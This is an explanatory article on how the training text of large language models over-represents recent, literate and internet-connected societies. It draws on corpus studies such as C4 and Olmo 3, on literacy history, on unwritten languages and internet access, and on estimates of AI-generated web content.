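# How AI training text over-represents recent, literate and connected societies

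## How human life becomes training text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about people from written text, and writing came late in human history. Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017), in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, dated remains of early *Homo sapiens* to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old. Ira Spar, in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Origins of Writing* (2004), dates the earliest stages of cuneiform, the script of ancient Mesopotamia, to between 3200 and 3000 BC, but says people in Syria and Turkey may have written some centuries earlier. Mass literacy developed only in the last two centuries. About one adult in ten could read in 1820, compared with 87 per cent now, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries ago, only 1 in 10 adults could read*. Tim Berners-Lee invented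 the web in 1989 at CERN, a physics laboratory, which put the software in the public domain on 30 April 1993, according to CERN's *The birth of the Web*.

Writing has existed for less than 2 per cent of the 300,000 years of human history, mass literacy for less than a tenth of 1 per cent, and the public web for about a hundredth of 1 per cent. The shares of human lives lived during these periods are larger, because far more people were alive in recent times. Even so, a program that learns from text will probably learn more about recent, literate and connected people than about anyone else.

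### What a language model trains on

In the first stage of training, developers give the program a stretch of text, have it predict the next token, and adjust its internal numbers to make the correct token a little more probable. A token is a word or part of a word. "Meat" is probably a single token, while a rarer word such as "ethnographer" may split into several. Developers call the text used in this stage the pretraining corpus and measure it in tokens. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens for the institute's Olmo 3 models. Web pages make up 76 per cent of it, academic documents nearly 14 per cent and computer code about 7 per cent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent.

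The web pages in Olmo 3's training data come from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. The foundation behind it runs a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves the pages it finds. The foundation releases each round of crawling as a separate snapshot. The August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages gathered in two weeks, about a third of them from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

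Raw snapshots contain a lot of spam, menus, error messages and repeated text, so developers filter them for quality before training. Some filters are simple rules about length or punctuation. Others are small classifiers, programs that score a page by how closely it resembles examples the developers have chosen.

Pretraining produces a program that can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs first on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and last by reinforcement learning, in which the program produces answers and a score determines which kind becomes more probable. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days they spent on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the examples included text that other models had written. A chatbot's answers about human behaviour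 therefore reflect both what the corpus contained on the subject and how post-training changed the way the program answers.

### A quarrel over meat

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, called the !Kung in older works, lived mainly by hunting and gathering until recent decades. In *Sharing, Talking, and Giving*, Marshall (1961) singled out meat-sharing and gift-giving as customs that helped them avoid ill will within and between bands. Polly Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) used 308 conversations to study how they hold one another to such customs. Peaceful Societies, a website at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, retells one of her cases. Some people in a camp began acting like big shots. Others made fun of them and, when that had no effect, criticized them harshly a few days later. Eventually people refused to share meat, and tempers rose.

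A stranger can cite this quarrel only because a record of it survived. Before such an event can become training text, someone has to talk about it, write it down, keep the writing and put it into digital form. Then a crawler has to find the text, it has to pass the filters, and developers have to include it in the final mix.

Most quarrels are spoken about but never written down. In one Ju/'hoansi camp, everyone knew about a quarrel, so nobody there needed a record of it. The Ju/'hoansi were also discreet. Two-thirds of the criticisms that the anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied started in groups without visitors, according to the website Peaceful Societies, which presumably makes them harder for a visiting researcher to record.

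Recording the event required an observer who happened to be there. Wiessner's notes came from eight weeks in 1974 and six weeks in 1996–1997, according to Peaceful Societies, or fourteen weeks out of some 1,200. Observers also choose what to record. For a related study of daytime and night-time talk, Wiessner took down conversations among five or more adults lasting at least 20 to 30 minutes, noting the topics, the speakers, the main points and any praise or criticism. That rule would exclude an exchange between two people, and even long conversations survived only as summaries. When she returned to these notes decades later, she found details missing. Peaceful Societies describes three trips between 2011 and 2013 on which she went over the old stories with the people concerned, which she could do because some of them were still alive.

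For most of the human past there was no such observer, and the arrival of writing did not change this at once. The Metropolitan Museum of Art counts about 6,000 of the earliest tablets from the culture around the city of Uruk, with some 38,000 lines in total. Temple estates used them to keep accounts, and some of the earliest signs are pictures of the grain, fish and animals being counted. A scribe in 3100 BC could record how much meat went to whom but could hardly describe an argument between two people, because scribes had trouble writing even names and verbs until they began to use signs for sounds, which they did consistently only after 2600 BC.

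Writing does not always survive. The Uruk tablets survive because clay is durable. Field notebooks survive if a family or an archive keeps them, and a published article survives because libraries hold copies.

Digitisation filters the surviving documents again. The usual method is to photograph a page and have software recognise the letters, but the software misspells some words and misses others. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 238 million academic PDFs and kept 108 million. They discarded, among others, those in which text recognition failed on more than one page in 250. They also removed documents that tie personal details to a named individual, unless the document was of a kind meant for the public. This sensibly protects privacy, but it would probably also exclude a scanned field notebook in which an anthropologist had written who insulted whom, while the published article would pass.

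A crawler then collects only what is open to it. The one that collected these PDFs started from academic sites and did not go behind paywalls. Wiessner's article is on a publisher's site, while the summary on Peaceful Societies is free to read. The easiest account of the quarrel for a crawler to find may well be a web page summarizing an article based on notes of what people said. By that stage, the jokes the camp made at the offenders' expense have been lost, along with the language people made them in.

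At the next stage, filters remove text by language. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. C4 kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99. Olmo 3's filters also kept only English text, so both would have excluded a transcript in Ju/'hoan. C4 might also have excluded an English translation, because its rules deleted lines that had fewer than three words or lacked closing punctuation, then discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules are reasonable for edited prose, but a faithful transcript of people interrupting each other could easily fail them.

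C4 also excluded every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities, and an honest record of a quarrel is likely to contain one. The list removed about a fifth of the tokens that the other rules had left. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the excluded documents and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual clusters; others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list removed 42 per cent of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those it labelled White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so the exact rates may be inaccurate, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

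For the more recent Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about spam, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion, though that step mostly removed extra copies rather than unique content. The developers then scored the remaining documents with a classifier trained to distinguish good text from a sample of ordinary web text. Their examples of good text were answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, along with several collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A page therefore scored well if it resembled a helpful explanation.

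About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix. To set the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of benchmark tasks, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics, technology and software. The researchers were not trying to represent humanity in proportion, and had no particular reason to, since their aim was a capable assistant.

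Suppose two flatmates fall out in 2024 over food missing from a shared fridge. One of them describes the dispute on a public forum the same evening and asks who was in the wrong, and forty strangers reply. The post completes four stages at once, because it is a written account, already digital, stored on a server, and in the words of someone who was there. It can still be lost, since some large forums now block crawlers or charge for access, and C4's rules would have removed the page for one swear word. But Olmo 3's web data ran to 31 December 2024, late enough to include the post, and a clear reply explaining who owed what to whom would resemble the forum answers that its classifier treated as good examples.

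The stages stand in series, so the chances multiply. If *p*₁ is the chance that anyone talks about an event, *p*₂ the chance that someone then writes it down, and so on, the chance that it reaches training is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆ × *p*₇.

If, purely for illustration, each stage let through one event in ten, one in ten million would reach the training text. If the first four chances were one, as they nearly are for the forum post, the figure would be one in a thousand. For a quarrel 50,000 years ago, *p*₂ is zero, so the product stays zero even with better scanning or looser filters. Archaeologists' books and papers about the people of that time can enter a corpus, but they infer a way of life from bones, tools and hearths, with no record of what anyone said. Statisticians speak of missing support when a group has no data at all, and so nothing that could be given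 more weight.

Some recent web pages do not originate in human experience. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Newer snapshots of the web therefore add recent text faster than they add recent first-hand human accounts.

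### The argument from missing lives

Psychologists have had a related problem. Their experiments drew mostly on people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies, but they often described the results as findings about people in general. The WEIRD population only partly overlaps with the people who write training text. A Roman senator whose letters are online did not live in an industrialized or democratic society, while a retired welder in Ohio may fit the acronym without ever having posted anything online.

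For language models the worry can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Pretraining corpora over-represent text from recent decades (temporal skew) and text by people who write, publish and go online (literacy skew).
2. The people who are missing behave, or behaved, differently from those who are present, and the differences are large enough to matter.
3. A model cannot recover these differences from what the corpus does contain, such as old books, histories and the ethnographic record, that is, the descriptions of societies that observers like Wiessner wrote.
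4. Claims about "human behaviour", whether people draw them from a model's output or build them into its design, need the wider range.

The "human behaviour" a model learns is a narrow, present-day sample, and nobody is justified in treating it as the behaviour of people in general.

The argument needs all four premises. Whether a corpus over-represents some societies depends on the comparison population, because it can be lopsided relative to everyone who has ever lived and much less so relative to everyone alive today. If people in all times and places behaved alike in the respects that matter, a corpus of forum posts would do as well as any other. If ethnographies and old texts carry enough information, a model could learn about foraging camps without first-hand accounts, much as an anthropology student does, and the skew would affect what it produces by default more than what it can produce.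 A firm that wants software to answer billing questions in 2026 makes no claim about humanity and may not need a model that covers a wider range of societies.

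## When the text in training corpora was written

The argument from missing lives starts from the claim that pretraining corpora over-represent text from recent decades. Checking this requires knowing when each text was written, which most corpora don't record. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large corpora and named only two with reliable creation dates, both collections of academic papers. In most of the others, a document's date shows when it was added to the dataset.

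### Four dates for one page

A web page has at least four dates: when someone wrote the text, when someone put it online, when a crawler saved it, and the period the text is about. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how programs answer questions about time, similarly distinguishes estimating when a document was created from estimating which period it is about.

Suppose a volunteer posted George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* on a website in 2012, a journalist published an article about Julius Caesar's Rome in 2020, and a crawler saved both pages in 2023.

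| | *Middlemarch* | Article on Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Text composed | about 1870 | 2020 |
| Page went online | 2012 | 2020 |
| Crawler saved it | 2023 | 2023 |
| Period it is about | about 1830 | first century BC |

Counting by crawl date puts both texts in 2023. Counting by the age of the page puts them in 2012 and 2020, so both seem recent. Counting by subject dates the article to antiquity and the novel to the late Georgian period. Only the composition date shows that one text is Victorian and the other is not.

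The date a text was composed matters most for temporal skew. A model can learn from *Middlemarch* how a Victorian writer described her parents' generation. It can learn from a journalist's 2020 article about the Romans what the journalist believed about them, which may be accurate and well sourced but is still a view from 2020. If the article quotes a letter by Cicero, the quoted lines were written about two thousand years ago, though they probably appear in a modern translation.

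Even ordinary institutional documents can describe events from long before they were published. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) used a language model to extract disasters from documents linked to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Of the 6,426 documents with a readable publication year, 73 per cent were published between 2010 and 2021, but the disasters in them covered a much longer period. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of text about the past but little that was written at the time. The paper also warns that the documents may over-represent disasters that people kept discussing for their impact or policy significance, so retrospective writing covers the past selectively.

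### Dating the pages of C4

Dodge and colleagues made an early attempt to date a web corpus. They drew a million web addresses at random from C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl, and looked up when the Internet Archive first recorded each one. The Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996. By this measure, 92 per cent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, though a noticeable amount dated from ten to twenty years before the crawl.

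Dodge and colleagues used the first archive date as a proxy because the true date of a web text is often impossible to obtain. The Archive had indexed only about 65 per cent of C4's addresses. If the 92 per cent refers to pages with an archive record, the share for the whole corpus could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if every unrecorded page were older, to 95 per cent, if every one were recent. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because the Archive has had more chances to find a page online for fifteen years than one that appeared last month.

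The proxy can also misdate a single page in either direction. The Archive sometimes first saves a page many months after it appears, which makes the page look newer than it is. Text can also look older than it is, because the Archive's first record is for an address, and the text at that address can change. A newspaper's front page first saved in 2003 keeps that date in 2019, even though all its text is new.

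These errors amount to months or years, but a larger limitation is that the method cannot return any date before 1996. It would count the *Middlemarch* page from 2012 among the 92 per cent, just as it would a restaurant review from that year. The measurement is good evidence that most of C4's pages were less than ten years old when the crawler saved them, but it cannot show how much of their text was written before the web existed.

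Elazar and colleagues later applied a similar method to several corpora, sampling 10,000 documents from each. They dated each document by its first archive date or the date it entered the dataset, whichever was earlier. RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models, and OSCAR, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, consisted mostly of documents from the five years before September 2023. The other corpora had more documents from the early 2010s and before.

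In the two academic collections, where the dates are real, a "non-negligible fraction" of the papers came from before the internet. Academic papers may well be older than web pages on average, but the contrast is also partly a product of the method, which could not have dated a 1950 text in the web corpora to 1950. The academic collections are also small, with about 60 billion tokens in the larger one compared with just over a trillion in RedPajama.

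### Newer corpora, sorted by crawl date

More recent studies cover much larger corpora, but they sort the text by the date of the crawl. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) assembled 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, totalling 29 trillion tokens of English text. They labelled each page with the month its snapshot was released, so a copy of the nineteenth-century novel *Middlemarch* would be dated 2013 in one snapshot and 2024 in another.

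In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) compared three widely used corpora year by year, using crawls from FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). In all three, documents grew longer over the years and their text became easier to compress. The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech also moved steadily away from those of 2013.

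Some of this change comes from the crawler. The sharpest shift in topics occurred in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl had just begun collecting pages within two links of the web's million most popular domains. Differences between text from 2016 and 2017 may therefore have little to do with how people wrote in those years.

To see whether the changes affect what models learn, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each corpus. They then measured how well it predicted text from every other year. A model's loss is a number that is higher the worse it predicts. If *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the cost of training on the wrong year is

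Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

Subtracting the second term corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The difference was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily as the years got further apart. It was also larger when the model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) had found something similar by training models on versions of C4 rebuilt from different years of Common Crawl. The models did worse on tasks whose data came from before or after the crawl, and substantial further training on the task did not remove the deficit. Both studies suggest that a gap of a few years between crawls measurably affects a model. They cannot show the effect of a century's gap, because all their text comes from crawls of the modern web.

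Researchers can estimate when a text was written, but it takes work. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) estimated publication dates for books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, by combining author records from Wikidata, the library's own catalogue and estimates from a language model. Several models were tested against a set of works with known dates. Web corpora are harder to date because they hold billions of pages, compared with Project Gutenberg's tens of thousands of books, and most of those pages have no catalogue entry and many have no named author.

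### Recent by centuries, stale by years

Training text can over-represent recent writing and still leave chatbots out of date, which their users often complain about. A page from 2016 is recent in the history of writing, but it predates this year's tax rules. New crawls contain many pages of that age because pages stay online and crawlers save them again.

Developers usually announce a cutoff date for a model, after which it has no training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a second date for each source, the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version that the model fits best. To find it, Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then had models predict the opening of every version and noted which month's versions the models predicted best.

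RedPajama includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model trained on it best predicted article versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the 5,000 articles and found that over 80 per cent were versions from before 2023. A crawl made in 2023 contained versions going back to 2016.

Part of the reason is that other websites copy Wikipedia articles and do not update them. RefinedWeb, a corpus used to train the Falcon models, excludes every page on Wikipedia's own site, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020. Developers remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. The models that closely matched their stated date were trained on the Pile, a corpus with relatively little crawled text whose makers deliberately included a fresh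 copy of Wikipedia three times.

The 5,000 articles are among the most heavily edited on Wikipedia, so they go out of date faster than most pages. An old copy of an article on a minor Victorian bishop, for example, may be identical to the current one. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to fast-changing articles and is not an estimate of how much of the corpus is stale.

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested whether the order of training data matters. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a page from the 2020 crawl may come after one from 2024. Fabre and colleagues trained two models of 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on shuffled snapshots from 2020 to 2024 and the other on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, saving a version of the second model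 after each year's data.

They tested both models on more than 7,000 facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. Most of the wrong options had been correct in a neighbouring year, so a model had to match the answer to the year to do well. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020, but its accuracy fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training data included crawls from that year. Each version of the chronological model did best on facts from the year before its training data ended.

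The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained on text from different years. The chronological model's training data included pages crawled in 2025, when people had had longer to write about 2024. But this difference in coverage does not explain why the performance of each yearly version peaked just before its cutoff. Several openly available models with ordinary training, including Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, also did worse as the questions became more recent.

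Fabre and colleagues suggest that repetition may be responsible. A page written in 2015 and still online in 2024 can appear in ten years of crawls, whereas one written in late 2024 has had hardly any chance to be copied. Writers also keep mentioning a coach or minister for years after the appointment. The amount of text about a fact therefore grows over time, at least while people remain interested in it.

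This lag hardly affects temporal skew. A corpus that leans towards 2019 rather than 2024 is no more useful to someone who wants to know how people settled quarrels in 1700. Correcting the lag might even make the skew slightly worse, because the chronological model lost some older facts as it learned newer ones. The older facts in that experiment dated only from the 2010s.

### How much older text could go in

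The archive dates cannot show how much old text a web corpus contains, but the amount of old text that has been digitised sets an upper limit on how much developers could include without repeating any.

One large supply of text comes from Harvard Library, whose books Google began scanning in 2006. For *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed the scans and released 983,004 volumes they believe are out of copyright, with 242 billion tokens in over 250 languages. They could date about 68 per cent of the full collection of nearly 1.08 million volumes. About 61 per cent of that collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and 37 per cent from 1880 to 1910.

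Digitised old text is therefore also skewed towards one period. Nearly nine in ten of the volumes that Cargnelutti and colleagues could date come from that one century, although people have been writing for five thousand years. The dates are those of publication, so an 1890 edition of Virgil counts as a book from 1890, which makes the collection look somewhat more Victorian than its contents are.

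*Introducing talkie* describes a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, all from before 1931. It gives a preliminary estimate that the collection could grow to "well over a trillion tokens".

A web corpus of 15 trillion tokens is a convenient size for comparison, at about half of what Li and colleagues collected and two and a half times the Olmo 3 corpus. The table gives each supply of old text as a percentage of each of these three corpora.

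| Supply of old text | Olmo 3 (5.93 trillion) | Web corpus of 15 trillion | TiC-LM (29 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books, 242 billion | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| talkie's training text, 260 billion | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| One trillion tokens | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |

These percentages are rough. The number of tokens in a text depends on how a program splits it, and Cargnelutti and colleagues counted 248 to 311 billion tokens in the same full collection, depending on which model's method they used. The first two rows may include many of the same books, so adding them together could count those books twice. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so their 29 trillion tokens include much text that recurs from month to month.

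Even so, the result does not depend much on the details. If developers added a trillion tokens of old text to a web corpus of 15 trillion, the old text would make up one-sixteenth of the total, and two trillion would make up just under an eighth. Unless the talkie estimate is far too low, text from before 1931 can be only a small part of a very large corpus, so the premise that training text skews recent holds at least for this period. Developers could raise the share by showing a model the same old books several times, as the makers of the Pile did with Wikipedia, but this would only give more weight to writers already in the corpus.

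### Why less gets in

Developers may use much less old text than is available. Cargnelutti and colleagues first released Institutional Books for non-commercial use only, and users had to accept the terms and give contact details before downloading it. Under those terms, a company could not simply add the books to a commercial model's training data. A corpus with a large share of books may also contain few old ones. According to figures compiled by Longpre and colleagues, books made up 16 per cent of the data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 4.5 per cent for the first LLaMA, but the figures do not show when the books were written.

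Copyright helps to explain which years are missing. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, gives the current United States cutoff as 1 January 1931. Libraries can freely share books published before that date, which moves forward by a year each January. Books from the decades after 1931 are mostly still in copyright, and there was no web to post them on when they were written. A developer who relies on free sources may therefore find it easier to collect text from 1900 than from 1960. This creates a dip in training data in the middle of the twentieth century, rather than an even decline towards the past.

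Copyright concerns can also keep recent text out of training corpora. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from its recent snapshots and stopped collecting them for this reason. This probably has little effect on the overall balance, because so much other recent text is available.

Old text also has to be scanned and converted to digital text before it can enter a corpus. About 71,000 volumes in Harvard's full collection had no usable text, nearly all because no scanned pages were available. In the rest, the software that recognises letters can misread a worn page or an unfamiliar typeface. These problems affect old documents more than new ones, since a page written on a computer doesn't need scanning. A filter that rejects garbled text, like the one for Olmo 3's academic PDFs, will therefore reject a larger share of old text than of new, even if nobody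 designed it to.

Even the composition date, which seemed the clearest of the four, can be hard to settle. The website that contributes the most text to C4 is Google's patent database, and Dodge and colleagues found that many of its patents began as paper documents. Software scanned some older foreign patents and then translated them into English. The ideas in a Japanese patent from 1975 would therefore date from that year, but software would have produced the English wording decades later.

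### Pages written by language models

Language models now add to the supply of present-day text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95 per cent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4 per cent). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019.

Programs that detect AI text sometimes miss it, and sometimes flag pages that predate chatbots. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often detectors raise false alarms by running them on the crawls from before 2022, since almost nothing in those can have come from a modern chatbot. They used texts of known origin to estimate how often detectors miss AI text. Their statistical model combines two detectors, corrects for both kinds of error, and lets the error rates differ by language and type of site.

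The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was higher on English pages than on others. It was 27.5 per cent on the least connected domains, which were mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, compared with 11.6 per cent on the few hundred most connected ones.

The firm Graphite found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, which seems to conflict with the rise that Visokay and colleagues found. As they point out, however, their result covers all pages online, old and new. If a steady, high share of new articles comes from models, the AI share of the whole web will still rise as those articles accumulate. That rise would normally slow over time, but Visokay and colleagues found a faster one. Part of the difference may come from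 pages that are not articles, or from owners using models to rewrite existing pages.

The estimate does not directly measure how much AI text is in training data. It counts pages rather than tokens, includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, and describes the crawl before developers filter it. But filtering does not remove all of this text. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two corpora that had already been filtered for quality. The estimated probability of AI text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. Phrases that models overuse, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern.

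## Who wrote the text: literacy, publication and internet access

The date of a text doesn't show what sort of person wrote it. A farm servant in Sweden in 1780 could probably read, because the Lutheran church expected parishioners to read their catechism and the clergy examined them on it. She was much less likely to be able to write. If she did send a letter, no printer would have published it, and the family that received it had little reason to keep it. Her minister wrote sermons, which a printer sold, and a library may have kept a copy that someone has since scanned. The only surviving record of the servant may be a note in the minister's register on how well she read.

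Some people never learn to read or write, others never publish, and some published work is lost or never put online. Only literate people could be authors, apart from those who dictated to someone else, so a literacy rate is roughly an upper limit on the share of a population whose writing a model might learn from. The real share is far lower.

### How historians estimate literacy

Commonly used estimates put the world's adult literacy rate at about 10 per cent in 1820, about 20 per cent in 1900, a little over 50 per cent in 1950 and 87 per cent now. Most of the Harvard volumes with a known date were published between 1820 and 1920, when most of the world's adults could not read. This is one reason old books lean towards the views of educated people.

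No survey measured world literacy in 1820, so historians infer it from documents made for other purposes. From 1754 the law in England required couples to sign the marriage register, and anyone who could not write made a mark, usually a cross. Around 1840 about two-thirds of grooms and half of brides signed their names. Signatures can understate literacy, because schools taught reading before writing and some people who made a cross could read a Bible. They can also overstate it, because some people had learned to write only their names. The registers also leave out people who never married.

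Censuses began to ask about literacy directly in the nineteenth century, but one member of a household often answered for everyone, and nobody tested the answers. The 1850 United States census asked about the literacy of free adults but not of enslaved people.

Many countries had neither registers of this kind nor censuses in 1820, so the world estimate depends heavily on how researchers fill those gaps. China had over a third of the world's population. In *Education and Popular Literacy in Ch'ing China* (1979), the historian Evelyn Rawski estimated that 30 to 45 per cent of Chinese men and 2 to 10 per cent of women in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries could read and write to some degree. At those rates, China alone would account for 6 to 10 percentage points of the world literacy rate, about as much as the usual estimate for the whole world. The result depends greatly on whether a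 shopkeeper who knew a few hundred characters counts as literate. Even if the usual world estimate were doubled, however, four in five adults would still have been unable to read.

The present literacy figure is more reliable, but it measures a basic skill. Countries generally count people as literate if they can read and write a short, simple statement about their daily life, and many people who can do this will never write a page for the public.

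### Languages without a written form

Some literate people have no established way to write the language they speak at home. The 28th edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,159 living languages, of which 3,011 (42 per cent) are likely unwritten, according to its *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)*. The 29th edition, from 2026, lists 7,170.

The number of unwritten languages is uncertain. Omniglot, a website about writing systems, cites the ScriptSource database, which lists 3,661 languages known to be written, 719 known to be unwritten and 2,586 whose status is uncertain. Ethnologue's count of 3,011 unwritten languages therefore probably includes many that nobody has checked. Languages are also sometimes counted as written even though hardly anyone uses their alphabets.

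The 42 per cent is a share of languages, not of people. About 1,400 living languages have fewer than 1,000 first-language speakers each, and many speakers of unwritten languages read and write a national language instead. Papua New Guinea has 841 living languages, and a schoolteacher from a village there may write English every day. Her emails are still text by someone from that village, though the jokes and insults she uses at home would probably lose something in English.

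The loss is much larger for past languages. Researchers writing in *Science* estimate that the number of languages peaked at more than 75,000 before the era of empires and colonialism, according to the Israeli news site ynet's report *מחקר* (2026). Fewer than a tenth as many are spoken today. Most of the languages that disappeared presumably left no text, since few societies had writing at the time.

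### Internet users and authors

An estimated 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion do not, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The people who are offline differ from the rest in ways that bear on how they live:

| Group | Online | Compared with | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | Low-income countries | 32% |
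| Urban residents | 82% | Rural residents | 63% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% | Everyone else | 74% |
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% |

The widest gaps in internet access are between rich and poor countries and between urban and rural areas. Small-scale societies are mostly rural and many are in poorer countries, so their members are probably less connected than the world average, although ITU does not count them separately.

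The online population was also much smaller when people wrote many of the pages now in training corpora. It was 15 per cent of humanity in 2005, passed 25 per cent in 2009 and reached half only in 2019, according to *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Most of the C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues could date first appeared in the archive between 2011 and 2019, when between a quarter and a half of the world was online.

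Not everyone who uses the internet writes on it. ITU counts anyone who has been online in the past three months as an internet user, including people who only watch videos or check prices. Most users have basic digital skills, but skills such as creating content are spreading more slowly, according to *ITU three quarters of the global population is using the internet*, TVBEurope's article on ITU's 2025 figures.

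People who post online differ widely in how much they write. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), the Pew Research Center found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 per cent of all tweets by American adults, while the median user posted twice a month. If the same ratio held for internet users everywhere, which nobody has shown, about 630 million people, or under 8 per cent of humanity, would write four-fifths of public posts.

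Companies, newspapers, universities and governments publish much of the web, and they employ people to write. Dodge and colleagues estimated that about half the pages in C4, an English corpus, were on servers in the United States. Very few were on servers in Nigeria or Pakistan, where tens of millions of people speak English. A server's location is weak evidence of where a writer lives, though, because a blogger in Lagos can use an American hosting company.

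### Javanese and Icelandic

The amount of text in a language does not reliably follow its number of speakers, which suggests that going online does not turn speakers into authors at a steady rate. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) point out that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000, yet Icelandic has a disproportionately large digital presence.

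Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages on two scales. The first, vitality, combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how reliably parents pass the language on and how much institutions use it. The second, digitality, combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an archive of language materials, and the datasets and models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Khanna and Li then divided the languages into four groups:

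| | Higher digital presence | Lower digital presence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher vitality | Strongholds, 33% | Invisible Giants, 27% |
| Lower vitality | Digital Echoes, 6% | Fading Voices, 36% |

The vitality and digital presence scales agree for the Strongholds and the Fading Voices, which together make up about two-thirds of languages. Speaker numbers therefore give some indication of digital presence, but they are a poor guide to any particular language. Nearly half of the languages with higher vitality have little presence online.

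The name "Invisible Giants" overstates the size of the roughly 2,000 languages it covers. Khanna and Li describe them as having millions of speakers, but even two million speakers each would total four billion people, about half of humanity, without counting English, Chinese, Hindi or Spanish. A language needed only an above-median vitality score to join the group, and the median language is small. The cut-offs are also doubtful, since an exact median split could not place 60 per cent of languages in the upper half for vitality.

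Khanna and Li attribute the gap mainly to colonial history and to institutions' later choices about where to invest. Iceland has a state, schools and publishers that use Icelandic. Most Javanese speakers live in Indonesia, and many write in Indonesian, the national language. They may have written a good part of the Indonesian web, so a shortage of Javanese text does not show that they are missing from training corpora. The corpora contain little of the way they talk to each other at home, including the levels of speech they use according to rank and familiarity.

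### Text by a people and text about them

English marriage registers contain text about a person and text by that person in a single entry. A clerk wrote the bride's name, parish and marital status, and she added a cross. A historian can learn a good deal about her from the entry, but the cross is the only part she wrote.

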